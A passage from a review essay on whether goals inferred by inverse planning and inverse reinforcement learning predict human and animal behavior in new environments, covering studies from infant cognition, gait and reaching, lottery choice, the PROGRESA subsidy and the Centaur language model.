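The two papers by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turn this kind of reasoning into mathematics. *Inverse planning* is the hypothesis that people infer others' goals by working backward through a model of how agents plan. The observer assumes that an agent chooses actions by a softmax rule like the one in the two-route maze, which gives the probability of any path for a given goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal for the observed path:

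P(goal | path, environment) ∝ P(path | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any behavior. The symbol ∝ means the observer rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To predict what the agent will do in a new environment, the observer works out how likely each path would be for each possible goal, then averages over the goals. If w is the old environment and w′ the new one, the equation in Baker and colleagues' 2006 paper is

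P(new path | old path, w, w′) = Σ P(new path | g, w′) · P(g | old path, w, w′),

with the sum running over goals g. The goal is the only thing that carries over from the old path to the new one. The observer works out the actions again from the new environment, just as the reward model did when the gate went in.

For example, suppose that in the removed-barrier test the circle's goal is either to reach the object by any route (prior 0.9) or to reach it by jumping (prior 0.1). Whatever its goal, the circle acts efficiently with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

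When an obstacle is in the way, jumping is efficient for both goals, so the observer can't infer from the jump which goal the circle has. Once the obstacle is gone, the probability of the straight path is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if the circle jumps when there is no obstacle, the observer has to consider that it might like jumping.

| What the observer saw first | Probability that the goal includes jumping | Predicted probability of the straight path |
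|---|---|---|
| Jumps over an obstacle | 10% | 82% |
| One jump over nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Two jumps over nothing | 90% | 18% |

An observer who expected past actions to be repeated would predict a jump in every row. The behavior of infants who saw an obstacle matched the prediction in the first row, and the behavior of those who saw no obstacle roughly matched the second. Baker and colleagues simulated the experiment and found a similar pattern: their model clearly favored the straight path after the obstacle, but barely distinguished between the paths when there had been none.

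Jumps over an obstacle can't rule out that the agent's goal is to reach the object by jumping, which is much like a reward that encodes the old policy. The observer predicts the straight path because the prior favors simple goals. People who reason this way rely on assumptions about what agents usually want, which could be wrong for an unusual agent, so they haven't solved the identifiability problem.

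### Predicting a path from a new start

Adults can give finer judgments than infants. In the first experiment in their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was to be the agent's. The wall in the agent's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others.

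Participants interpreted the same steps differently in the two mazes. When the agent walked around a solid wall, they considered A and B about equally likely to be its goal. When it walked around a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. A table of the agent's moves would be the same for both mazes, so it doesn't contain this information.

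Even so, a very simple rule did almost as well overall. Under this rule, which uses only the agent's latest move, the agent's goal is whatever it just moved toward. The rule's predictions correlated at 0.96 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The rule failed mainly on a small set of trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the whole path was not. On most trials, therefore, a model's good match with people's judgments was no evidence that people were thinking about plans.

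In the third experiment, 23 participants predicted which path an "alien" would take from a new starting point. They first watched it travel to a marked goal, then saw two possible paths, one going directly to the goal and the other detouring through a spot the alien might have been visiting on purpose. They rated which path was more likely on a nine-point scale, then saw another example and rated the paths again, up to four examples in each of eight conditions.

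Baker and colleagues compared four models of how participants made these judgments. In the *single-goal* model, the alien wants only to reach its final destination. In the *subgoal* model, it can also have one stop along the way. In the *goal-switching* model, it can change its goal after any move. The *heading* model is the simple rule about the latest move.

| Model | Correlation with participants' predictions | Why it did well or badly |
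|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | 0.96 | Learns that the alien intends to visit a particular spot |
| Goal-switching | 0.54 | Treats a detour as a change of mind, so expects more arbitrary changes |
| Heading | 0.54 | Same problem, with a possible change after every move |
| Single-goal | −0.03 | Always predicts the direct path |

The last two models to include a changing goal did not naturally make predictions for a new start, so Baker and colleagues extended them to do so. The 0.54 figure is for the extended versions.

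Participants became more confident in predicting a detour when the alien had gone far out of its way, and when it had passed through the same spot from several starting points. This fits the idea that they were weighing evidence for a subgoal. Baker and colleagues found a similar result in 2006 with 16 people who watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese. At first they expected the mouse to take the direct path from a new start, but after seeing more detours through the same unmarked place, they increasingly expected another.

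In the 2009 experiment, only the starting point in the maze changed between observation and prediction, so the experiment didn't test whether participants could adapt their predictions to new walls or new rules of movement. The models it compared all used inferred goals and differed in the kind of goal. None simply copied past actions, for example by predicting that the alien would return to places it had often visited.

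One condition gives some evidence against that sort of copying. The alien repeatedly passed through the same spot because a wall left it no shorter route, and participants did not infer that it wanted to go there. An observer who only counted visits would have expected the alien to return to the spot. But the correlation of 0.96 doesn't measure how well such a rule would have done overall.

### A predator in new environments

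In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), participants controlled a robot that collected coins on a map of hexagonal cells while a "blob monster" sought only one of three things: blue trees, red ground or the robot. Each game took place on a new map, but the monster's preference stayed the same.

In the first experiment, 150 participants predicted the monster's next move before seeing it. They did much better than chance and improved both within each game and across games. After each game they rated how strongly the monster preferred each feature, and 99.3% of them gave more accurate ratings than expected from someone who had learned nothing.

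Wise and colleagues then compared models of the participants' predictions. The simplest *policy-learning* model predicts that the monster will repeat its last move. A second keeps a running estimate of how often the monster makes each move and gives recent moves more weight. A third also raises its estimate for moves to neighboring cells. The *goal-inference* model computes the best route from the monster's preference and the new map, then uses that route to predict the next move.

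The goal-inference model fitted the participants' predictions much better than policy learning did. A mixture of goal inference and the third policy-learning model fitted best, with an average weight of 0.87 on goals. An observer who used the same weights for the two-route animal would predict that, after the gate went in, it would take the short route on about 0.87 × 12% + 0.13 × 88% = 22% of runs.

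The weights varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and goal inference alone was the best model for more participants than any other. The average mixture may therefore reflect a group in which most people reasoned almost entirely from goals and some relied more on past moves. Wise and colleagues tested the mixture only after their planned comparison, so this result is more tentative than the advantage of goal inference over policy learning.

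Two design choices made goal inference easier to find in this study. Participants knew from the instructions that a preference for one of the three features guided the monster, so they didn't have to discover that it had a goal. The goal-inference model also received the monster's true preference, so it could make good predictions from the first move of the first game, when participants could only guess what the monster wanted.

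The policy-learning models were also weak competitors, because they learned about the monster's moves but did not use the trees and ground on each new map. A policy such as "move toward the nearest blue tree" would use these features and often transfer without any planning. Wise and colleagues probably reduced this problem by designing maps on which the monster's behavior was not trivially linked to the features. Participants also saw the monster's move after each prediction, so they could have learned something about its habits on that map by the middle of a game. Their first predictions on each new map would be the cleanest test.

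A separate analysis compared models of how participants had worked out the monster's preference. A model based on testing hypotheses about the preference against planned routes fitted the ratings better than several simpler ones, including models based only on which features the monster moved toward. But its adjusted R² was only 0.09, so it explained little of the variation in the ratings. Although participants clearly learned the preference, how they learned it remains fairly uncertain.

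In the second experiment, 80 participants had to act on their predictions. They knew that the monster liked trees. They could head for a rich cluster of coins or a poorer area, and on three of the six maps, the monster's route to the trees passed through the rich cluster. Participants typically avoided the cluster on those maps and went there on the others. A model in which players plan around the monster's preference fitted these choices better than models in which they ignore the monster or expect it to move at random.

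This is good evidence that people can use a known goal to predict behavior on a new map. Wise and colleagues told participants the goal, so it doesn't test whether people can infer one. A third experiment, with 280 participants, gives a little evidence that they can. Some participants knew the monster's preference from the start and others had to work it out, but the two groups spent about the same amount of time in the rich area. Participants spent less time there when the monster's moves were partly random.

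### Predicting from an agent's beliefs

The two-route animal takes the gated corridor on its first run because it doesn't yet know about the delay. Baker and colleagues (2009) assume that agents know the whole environment, so their model leaves out such cases. They describe it as a special case of a broader theory in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to see.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built software that tracks simulated pedestrians as they walk to 24 locations of six types. Every location is open, but a pedestrian may believe that some are closed. The software separately estimates what each pedestrian wants and which places they think are open, then predicts a destination from those estimates and the path so far.

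Doering and colleagues could then change one estimate without changing the others. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferred activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to the new activity. When they marked a location as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the software gave it a lower probability, although the effect was more complicated than a simple drop. A model that predicts destinations directly from past paths doesn't allow either change.

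However, the simulated agents were designed to act on beliefs and desires, and the software learned from the correct answers for both. Its success shows that a machine can make this kind of prediction when agents do act that way. It is not evidence that people predict in the same way, or that the method would work on real pedestrians, whose beliefs can't be observed directly.

### When people copy and when they infer

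Copying an action and inferring its goal can go together. In another experiment by Gergely and colleagues, infants watched an adult turn on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her wrapped in a blanket as if she were cold, so she couldn't use her hands. A week later, most infants who had seen her hands free pressed the box with their foreheads. Only a few of the others did, and the rest used their hands.

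On the inverse-planning account, the infants copied the unusual action only when nothing in the situation explained it. An adult who uses her forehead when her hands are free probably has a reason, so infants infer that the action is part of her goal. The same reasoning applies to a jump with no obstacle. The blanket may also have distracted infants from her head movement, which would have made them less likely to copy it whatever they thought about her reasons.

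Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, separated copying from inference by varying whether an agent shared the observer's tastes. Their 43 participants watched two agents choose between slot machines that paid out three kinds of food with different probabilities. One agent liked the same foods as the participant, and the other had different preferences. Participants never saw which food a machine delivered. On a third of trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing they would be asked to eat the food from one of those choices.

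The participants had already learned what each agent liked, so, unlike in most IRL, they didn't have to infer a reward function. They used those preferences and the agents' choices to infer what the machines gave out. Both kinds of inference rely on the same relationship between goals, environment and actions, but here the unknown is part of the environment rather than the goal.

Simple imitation works with the similar agent but leads to bad choices with the dissimilar one. Collette and colleagues strengthened imitation by adding a model that reverses the dissimilar agent's choices, so the participant avoids the agent's favorite machine. This model can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a participant values chips at 10, nuts at 8 and raisins at 0, while the agent values them at 0, 8 and 10. If each machine pays out only one food, the agent will choose the nut machine nearly as often as the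 raisin machine. Reversing its choices makes nuts look almost as bad as raisins, although the participant likes nuts nearly as much as chips.

In the experiment, too, the middle machine best distinguished the models. Inference about the payouts fitted participants' choices better than imitation did, both overall and for almost every individual. Participants chose their best machine about equally often after watching either agent, but after watching the dissimilar agent they chose the middle machine less often and the worst machine more often, so inference did not make the two agents equally easy to learn from.

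Brain scans taken during the task partly support this. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much the slot machine was worth to the agent, whether or not the participant had the same tastes. This suggests that participants kept track of the agent's values separately from their own. But the slot machines stayed the same throughout, so the study can't show how well participants would have predicted the agents' behavior if the payouts had changed.

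People also seem to switch between inferring goals and using simpler strategies, depending on how well they expect each to work. Wise and colleagues report this finding in their summary of earlier research on observational learning. Psychologists call this switching *arbitration*. Charpentier and colleagues (2020) studied arbitration between copying others' choices and inferring their goals.

Switching makes sense because copying past actions fails when something relevant changes, and inferring a goal doesn't help much when the observer knows too little about the new environment. Someone who sees the gate in the short corridor but doesn't know how long the delay lasts can't calculate the 12% from the animal's step cost. They might do better to expect the usual 88% until they have watched the animal wait at the gate.

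## Do objectives inferred from people's own behavior predict them in new situations?

The ideal test for learning about the actors themselves would infer a reward and fit a policy from one person's behavior, then compare how well each predicts that same person's behavior in a changed environment. Hardly any study of people does all of this. Movement researchers change the environment carefully, but they usually assume an objective instead of inferring one. Economists and psychologists infer objectives from choices, but they often test them on other people or on a task that differs in many ways at once.

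### Changing the cheapest way to walk

At any given speed, people tend to step at the rate that uses the least energy. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (2015), Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether people still do so when that rate changes. Nine people walked on a treadmill in exoskeletons, motorized braces that could resist the motion of their knees. Without added resistance, they took about 1.8 steps per second. On one day the resistance grew as they stepped faster, so a slower rate than usual used the least energy. On another day it grew as they stepped more slowly, so a faster rate than usual used the least energy.

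A policy fitted to ordinary walking predicts the usual step rate on both days, but a walker who minimizes energy would take slower steps on one day and faster steps on the other.

The fitted policy predicted the participants' behavior correctly for the first 12 minutes, because nobody changed their step rate. The experimenters then had each participant spend 15 minutes trying many different rates, some freely chosen and some set by a metronome. When the participants could choose again, they immediately shifted toward the rate that took less energy.

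| | Resistance grows with faster steps | Resistance grows with slower steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from energy cost | Slower steps | Faster steps |
| Prediction from fitted policy | No change | No change |
| First 12 minutes | No significant change | No significant change |
| After trying many rates | 5.7% slower | 6.9% faster |
| Energy saved compared with the old rate | 8.1% | 4.0% |

To test whether participants only wanted less resistance at the knee, Selinger and colleagues made the step rate with the least resistance different from the one with the least energy use. When a metronome held people at a low-resistance rate and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a rate with more resistance but lower total energy use. Another objective, such as stability, could still explain the behavior, but it would have to predict shifts in both directions and of about the same size.

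Selinger and colleagues chose energy use as the objective in advance, based on decades of earlier research, and measured it from the participants' breathing instead of inferring it from their step rates. This measurement is independent of the behavior it has to predict, which avoids the problem of a reward that merely restates the old policy. But the experiment therefore tested a well-known objective, not a method for discovering unknown ones.

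When the experimenters switched the resistance off, the participants kept their new step rate for several minutes, even though their old rate once again used the least energy. In that respect, they behaved as if they had replaced one stored policy with another.

### Why most people kept their old step rate

In 2019, Selinger, Wong and colleagues, in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, looked more closely at those first 12 minutes. They tested 36 people, using only the resistance that grows with faster steps. For their simulations they described the energy cost with a simple formula. If a is the percentage change from the usual step rate, and walking at the usual rate without resistance costs 1, then

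cost without resistance = 1 + a²/1000

cost with resistance = 1 + a²/1000 + a/60 + 1/4.

The first cost is lowest at a = 0. The second is lowest at a ≈ −8.3, where it is 1.18, compared with 1.25 at the usual rate. A walker who knew the second formula would slow down immediately and lower the cost by about 6%.

Only six of the 36 people found the energy saving without help, slowing their steps by 8.0% on average. The other 30 stayed at about their usual rate. The six had initially varied more from step to step, by 1.5% compared with 1.1% for the others, so they may have come across the rates that used less energy by accident. But across all 36 people, this natural variability accounted for only 22% of the variation in how much they adapted.

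The others began to adapt right after walking in a way that used less energy. People whom the metronome had held at a slow step rate, which used little energy, moved toward the new optimum when it stopped, while those held at a fast rate, which used a lot, went back to their usual rate. Another group followed a metronome that swept slowly through the whole range and ended at the usual rate. They stayed there, although they had just experienced how much energy every rate in the range used.

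Some participants first walked at 15% below their usual step rate, which is slower than the optimum. After the metronome stopped, they gradually increased their rate and settled at about 6.6% below usual, a rate they had not yet practiced with the resistance on. If they had returned to the most energy-efficient rate they had already practiced, they would have stayed at 15% below. This gradual change suggests that they kept adjusting their steps as long as each adjustment saved energy.

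The energy objective is therefore much better at predicting where people end up than when they start to change. The fitted policy would have forecast the first 12 minutes better for 30 of the 36 people. Unlike the two-route animal on its first run past the gate, the walkers could feel the change at every step. Forecasting their behavior requires a planner that includes how people search for better options, which an observer can't infer from the energy cost alone.

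### Reaching against a force

Reaching movements allow more detailed predictions. In an experiment by Izawa, Rane and colleagues (2008), in *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization*, people held the handle of a robotic arm and reached for a target 9 cm away in about half a second. The robot pushed the hand sideways, with a force proportional to the hand's speed. On one view of adaptation, people learn to cancel such a force so that their hand returns to its usual straight path. Izawa and colleagues assumed instead that people look for the movement with the lowest cost. In simplified form, the cost is

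w_p · (distance from the target at the end)² + w_v · (speed at the end)² + w_r · (sum of squared motor commands),

where the three weights set the importance of accuracy, stopping and effort.

The best path under this objective first curves against the push, while the hand is slow and the push is weak, and then lets the push carry the hand back toward the target. In the simulations, this path took about 16% less total force than a straight one. If the strength of the push varies unpredictably from one reach to the next, curving against it becomes risky, so the best path curves less.

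Twenty-eight people practiced for three days, half with a steady push and half with a variable one. As predicted, their hand movements curved against the steady push, and curved less when the push varied. Izawa and colleagues also predicted how people would handle a push that averaged zero but varied a lot. They expected people to start faster, leaving time to slow down near the target, and to move in two segments when the hand had to pass through a halfway point. They observed both tendencies.

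Outperforming the cancellation theory is more impressive than outperforming a policy that ignores the force, because the cancellation theory also takes the force into account. However, Izawa and colleagues assumed the cost function rather than inferring it from ordinary reaches. They also tested people after long practice in the new environment.

A later experiment is less favorable to the same theory. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, let people adapt to a sideways push and then removed it without warning on occasional reaches. If the participants had worked out new motor commands for the push, their hands should have veered the other way, mirroring the path they took when they first felt it. The path did not fit this prediction in ten participants and fit only partly in eight. Two others never improved with practice.

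Moullet and colleagues think people may adapt by aiming at a shifted target and otherwise reaching as before. This would make adaptation more like a correction to an old policy than a new plan. But their prediction also relied on a detailed model of how the arm carries out a movement, so the assumed objective could be right even if the model of the planner is wrong.

People can also fail to adjust when only the required accuracy changes. Orban de Xivry (2013), in *Trial-to-Trial Reoptimization of Motor Behavior Due to Changes in Task Demands*, had people reach for a target that was either 0.5 cm or 8 cm wide. On some trials a robot forced the hand to finish 2 cm from the center, which is a miss for the narrow target but a hit for the wide one. How strongly people resisted the robot depended on the target's width when the width stayed the same for a whole block of trials, but not when it changed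 at random from trial to trial. An objective inferred from the constant-width blocks would therefore have mispredicted the random trials.

### Inferring what walkers value

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) inferred an objective from the movements of people walking through a virtual room, where they could follow a path, collect targets and avoid obstacles. They used a form of IRL that divides the task into modules, one for each kind of object, and estimates a reward r and a discount factor γ for each module. An object d steps away then contributes about r·γᵈ to the value of a move toward it.

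For example, suppose a target has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and an obstacle has a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.5. At five steps away, the target contributes 0.33 and the obstacle only −0.03, but at one step away they contribute 0.8 and −0.5. Someone with these values would plan ahead for targets but react to obstacles only when close to them.

The estimated rewards and discount factors predicted people's routes accurately across participants and tasks, and an artificial agent given them also reproduced complex human paths in new environments. This is closer to the ideal test than the studies of step rates and reaching, because the objective was inferred from behavior. But rearranging familiar objects is a mild change. A policy that takes the distance and direction of each nearby object as inputs could also handle it, without using any rewards. It would be easier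 to tell whether people were following such a policy or pursuing rewards if the experimenters changed how the walker's movements worked, for example by making turns in the virtual room slower than turns of the body.

### Predicting the value of lotteries

Economists have inferred objectives from choices for much longer. They often offer people a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10, and find the sure amount they consider equally good, called the *certainty equivalent*. This lottery pays $5 on average, so someone who would accept $3 instead dislikes risk.

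The classic explanation is *expected utility*. It gives each prize a utility, weights the utilities by their probabilities, and treats a sure amount as equally good if it has the same utility as the weighted average. *Cumulative prospect theory* also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

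w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂),

where v gives the value of money and w distorts the probabilities. In the terms used for IRL, v is the reward and the rule for combining values belongs to the planner.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared these theories with two flexible machine learning methods. One was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It receives the prizes and probabilities of each lottery and assumes nothing about what people want. A fair test of a reward needs this stronger kind of rival, a policy that takes the environment as an input.

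The data came from 44 pools of experimental participants in 14 published papers. When the team fitted and tested each model within the same pool, both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The differences were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model in one pool and used it, without refitting, to predict another. Some pools are harder to predict than others, because people in them give more varied answers to the same question. The team therefore divided each error by the best that any of the methods could do when fitted to the second pool directly:

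normalized transfer error = (error in the new pool of a model fitted elsewhere) / (lowest error of any method fitted to the new pool).

Suppose a model fitted in Germany typically misses the answers in Peru by $6, and the best method fitted to the Peruvian answers misses them by $4. The normalized transfer error is then 6/4 = 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that the transferred model predicts the Peruvian answers as well as the best method fitted to them.

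Over all pairs of pools, the 5th percentile of this measure was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest. The 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. The two transferred equally well in the easiest cases, but the random forest's worst failures were much larger. The random forest would usually have done better in a held-out test within each pool, but prospect theory did better when tested across environments.

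The cause seems to be differences between the lotteries rather than between the people. In one of the 14 papers, participants in 30 countries valued almost the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis on these pools alone, they could not distinguish the methods' raw transfer errors, though a small gap remained after normalizing. The flexible methods predict well for new people but poorly for lotteries unlike those in their training data.

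A simple example from Andrews and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose the only record is that someone valued a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted to this record predicts $3 for every lottery, even one that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and so can't pay less than $10. Expected utility, fitted to the same record, predicts a little under $11 for that lottery.

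The real data show a similar pattern. In three of the pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models learned from one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For the other pairs of pools, the ratio was about 1.4. The gap was also smaller when the models learned from three pools at once.

This is some of the best evidence that a model with an objective can predict better than one without in a new environment, even if it predicts worse in the original one. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the objective itself. The tree's mistake in the example has little to do with what people want. Training the tree to predict where the sure amount falls between the two prizes would prevent the mistake without any theory of risk. A random forest trained this way might close much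 of the gap.

The test also covered only one kind of task, and the estimates came from the answers of different people than those in the new pool. Andrews and colleagues note that their guarantees depend on new pools arising in a similar way to the old ones, which is unlikely when a government introduces a new policy.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called *completeness*, which answers a different question. It is the share of the possible improvement over a naive model that a theory achieves:

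completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

If a naive guess misses by $10, the theory by $7 and the best possible model by $6, the theory is 75% complete, because it achieves $3 of the possible $4 improvement. Several studies have found that economic models are nearly complete for predicting how people value simple lotteries. This leaves little to explain in those data, but it doesn't show how well the models will predict behavior elsewhere. Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be worth more than a very accurate model of one domain, because what people learn in one setting can then guide decisions in another.

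### The same person in different tasks

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, measured the risk preferences of 1,507 people with six methods. The methods gave different estimates of how much risk each person would take, of which people were the most cautious, and of the prospect theory parameters that best described each person. If people had a stable taste for risk, someone who is cautious in one task should be cautious in others. The results differed partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference for risk when asked for one, instead of using one they already have.

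This can be true even though prospect theory transferred well between pools. Suppose everyone's attitude to risk were drawn at random at the start of each task. The average answer in a large pool would hardly change from task to task, so a model fitted to one pool could predict the average in another, but not which individuals would gamble. An IRL model of a particular person requires that person's preferences to be stable across tasks.

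Models of learning have the same problem. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 in a single session. They fitted reinforcement learning models, in which each outcome r changes a person's estimate V of an option's value:

new V = V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. A second parameter, much like the sensitivity β in the softmax rule, describes how consistently the person picks the better option. The consistency of people's choices in one task helped to predict their consistency in another, but less well than if the parameter had been fully stable. There was no evidence that learning rates carried over between tasks, and some parameters changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

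These parameters describe the planner, not the reward, and a change in the learning rate isn't necessarily a sign of instability. A sensible learner would use a high rate to keep up when the best option switches often, and a low rate to avoid overreacting when rewards are noisy but the best option stays the same. An observer could perhaps predict this difference if the model included a rule for setting the learning rate, which might transfer better than the rate itself.

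Friedman, Isaac and colleagues make the broadest case against inferred attitudes to risk in their book *Risky Curves* (2014). They argue that after decades of fitting curved utility functions to people's choices, economists have little evidence that these curves predict what individuals do in new settings better than simple alternatives. Isaac and James had earlier estimated the same people's risk preferences from two market procedures, and even the ranking of who was more risk-averse differed between the two.

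Friedman and colleagues propose that economists look instead at people's circumstances. Suppose a tenant has $80 and must pay $100 in rent tonight or face eviction. The tenant will bet $20 on a coin toss, but would refuse the same bet with $100 in hand. The tenant may value every dollar equally and simply want to avoid eviction, but an observer who fits a utility curve to these choices would conclude that the tenant likes risk below $100 and dislikes it above. The curve mixes a feature of the environment into the tenant's preferences, much as a shaped reward includes the old dynamics, so it will give wrong predictions once the rent is paid.

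This objection is strong against treating a fitted curve as a permanent trait, but weaker against inferred objectives in general. An observer who includes the rent in the environment can still infer that the tenant wants money and a place to live. Andrews and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they compared the theories with flexible methods, not with a simple rule such as the average payout.

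### Predicting a school subsidy

Robert Lucas's criticism of fitted decision rules applies directly to new government policies, and one well-known study tested an economic model against such a policy. In the late 1990s the Mexican government began a program, PROGRESA, that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. It introduced the program in randomly chosen villages first, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing those villages with the others.

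In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) built a model of how parents decide whether to have more children and whether to send them to school or to work. They estimated parents' preferences from families without the subsidy, then used those preferences to predict the program's effects. The predictions tracked the experimental results.

None of the families used to fit the model had ever received a subsidy for attending school. But children's wages varied from place to place, and a wage is what a family gives up when a child goes to school. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and a child who could earn 30. With a subsidy of 10, the family has 110 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 has the same two options without a subsidy. In general, a family with income y and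 child wage w that is offered a subsidy b has the same options as an unsubsidized family with income y + b and child wage w − b.

Todd and Wolpin used this equivalence in a later paper, *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (2008), to predict the effects of subsidies without estimating a utility function. An observer can look up how often families with an income of 110 and a child wage of 20 choose school, which amounts to using a fitted policy with the right inputs. But the observer still needs some theory to know which families to compare. The comparison works only if parents care about how much money they have and whether their child is in school, not about where the money comes from.

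The subsidy's effects were easier to predict than those of new dynamics would have been, as with the known charge for pressing a button. Units were not a problem because wages and subsidies are both in pesos. Todd and Wolpin built their model after the experiment had ended, so this was not a blind forecast. But they did not fit it to the subsidized families' later choices, and they could check its predictions against trustworthy results from the randomized villages, which few tests of inferred human objectives can combine.

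### Predicting choices without a reward

A large enough fitted policy might make inferred rewards unnecessary. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far. Its training involves no explicit reward or planner for the participant.

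Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in nearly every experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested it on tasks that differed from those in its training. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets but kept the same structure. In another, people chose among three options, whereas the most similar training tasks had two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which the training experiments did not include. Centaur did better than the original language model in all of these tests.

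These results seriously challenge the view that fitted policies fail whenever the task changes. But the changes differ from the gate in the two-route maze. A new story leaves the dynamics unchanged, so a reward model, too, would predict no change in behavior. Centaur is also given each participant's earlier choices in the new task before it predicts the next one. If a participant had already turned away from the gated corridor five times, a model could predict a sixth turn from those choices, with little need to model the gate. Predicting the first choice after the change would be a better test.

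Centaur's critics have found several ways in which it doesn't behave like a person:

- Bowers and colleagues (2025) report that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven.
- Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it generate its own choices instead of predicting the next choice of a real participant. Its behavior then differed systematically from people's.
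- Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People's answers changed accordingly, but Centaur's often did not.

The third criticism is the most relevant to changed environments, because a model that misses a small but important change in a description would also miss the gate. The memory test is less relevant to forecasting, although it counts against Centaur as an account of how people think. None of the critics has compared Centaur with an inferred reward on the same change in dynamics, so it is still unclear which would predict people better.

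A clear win for Centaur would show that an observer can predict behavior well without writing the objective down. It would not show that people lack objectives, because the language model had already learned from a huge amount of text about people pursuing goals and may use some of that knowledge when it predicts a choice.

### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to estimate how much people value helping others. Their 300 participants in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a video game about making onion soup. Each participant controlled a cook whose onions were close to the stove. A second cook, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. Participants could help by placing onions on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left them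 less time to make their own soup.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used this round to estimate a separate reward function for each group. An onion in the other cook's hands had a higher value in the Latino group's reward function.

To test whether these rewards generalize, they then applied them without further training to six new kitchen layouts, where helping took more or less effort than before. They also applied them to a different problem, in which an agent decides at each step whether to give money to a poorer agent. They matched the features of the two problems by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The reward for the other agent having the resource was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, compared with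 1 for having it oneself. The agent with the Latino group's reward was more inclined to share in every layout and donated more often.

All of these tests used artificial agents. No participant played in the new layouts or made the donation decisions, so Oliveira and colleagues did not check whether the inferred rewards predict people's own later choices. An agent that gets more reward from another's gain will tend to give more, whether or not the people whose behavior was used to estimate that reward would. The team acknowledges that people would have to play the donation game to test the prediction, and leaves this to future research. It also mentions Cronk's finding that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

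The participants did make some later choices in the original kitchen. In the second round they took the side with the long walk, and the computer helped a randomly chosen half of them. In the third round they returned to the easier side. Those who had been helped now shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. The reward functions have no feature for having received help, so with everything else fixed they predict the same sharing in the third round as in the first. That prediction was wrong for the participants who had been helped.

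## Have rewards inferred from animal behavior been tested in new environments?

Researchers have used IRL to infer what worms, mice, rats, pigeons and seabirds are trying to do from their movements. The main worm and mouse studies test the inferred rewards on held-out behavior from the same environments used for fitting. They don't report a test in which the dynamics changed between fitting and prediction. In many classic experiments, researchers changed a maze after training, but they usually didn't infer a reward first.

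### Worms on a temperature gradient

The worm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it last had plenty of food. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, raised worms at 20°C and placed 80 to 150 at a time in the middle of a plate that was cooler at one end. The three plates ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C, and 20 to 26°C. Over the next hour, well-fed worms gathered around 20°C on all three.

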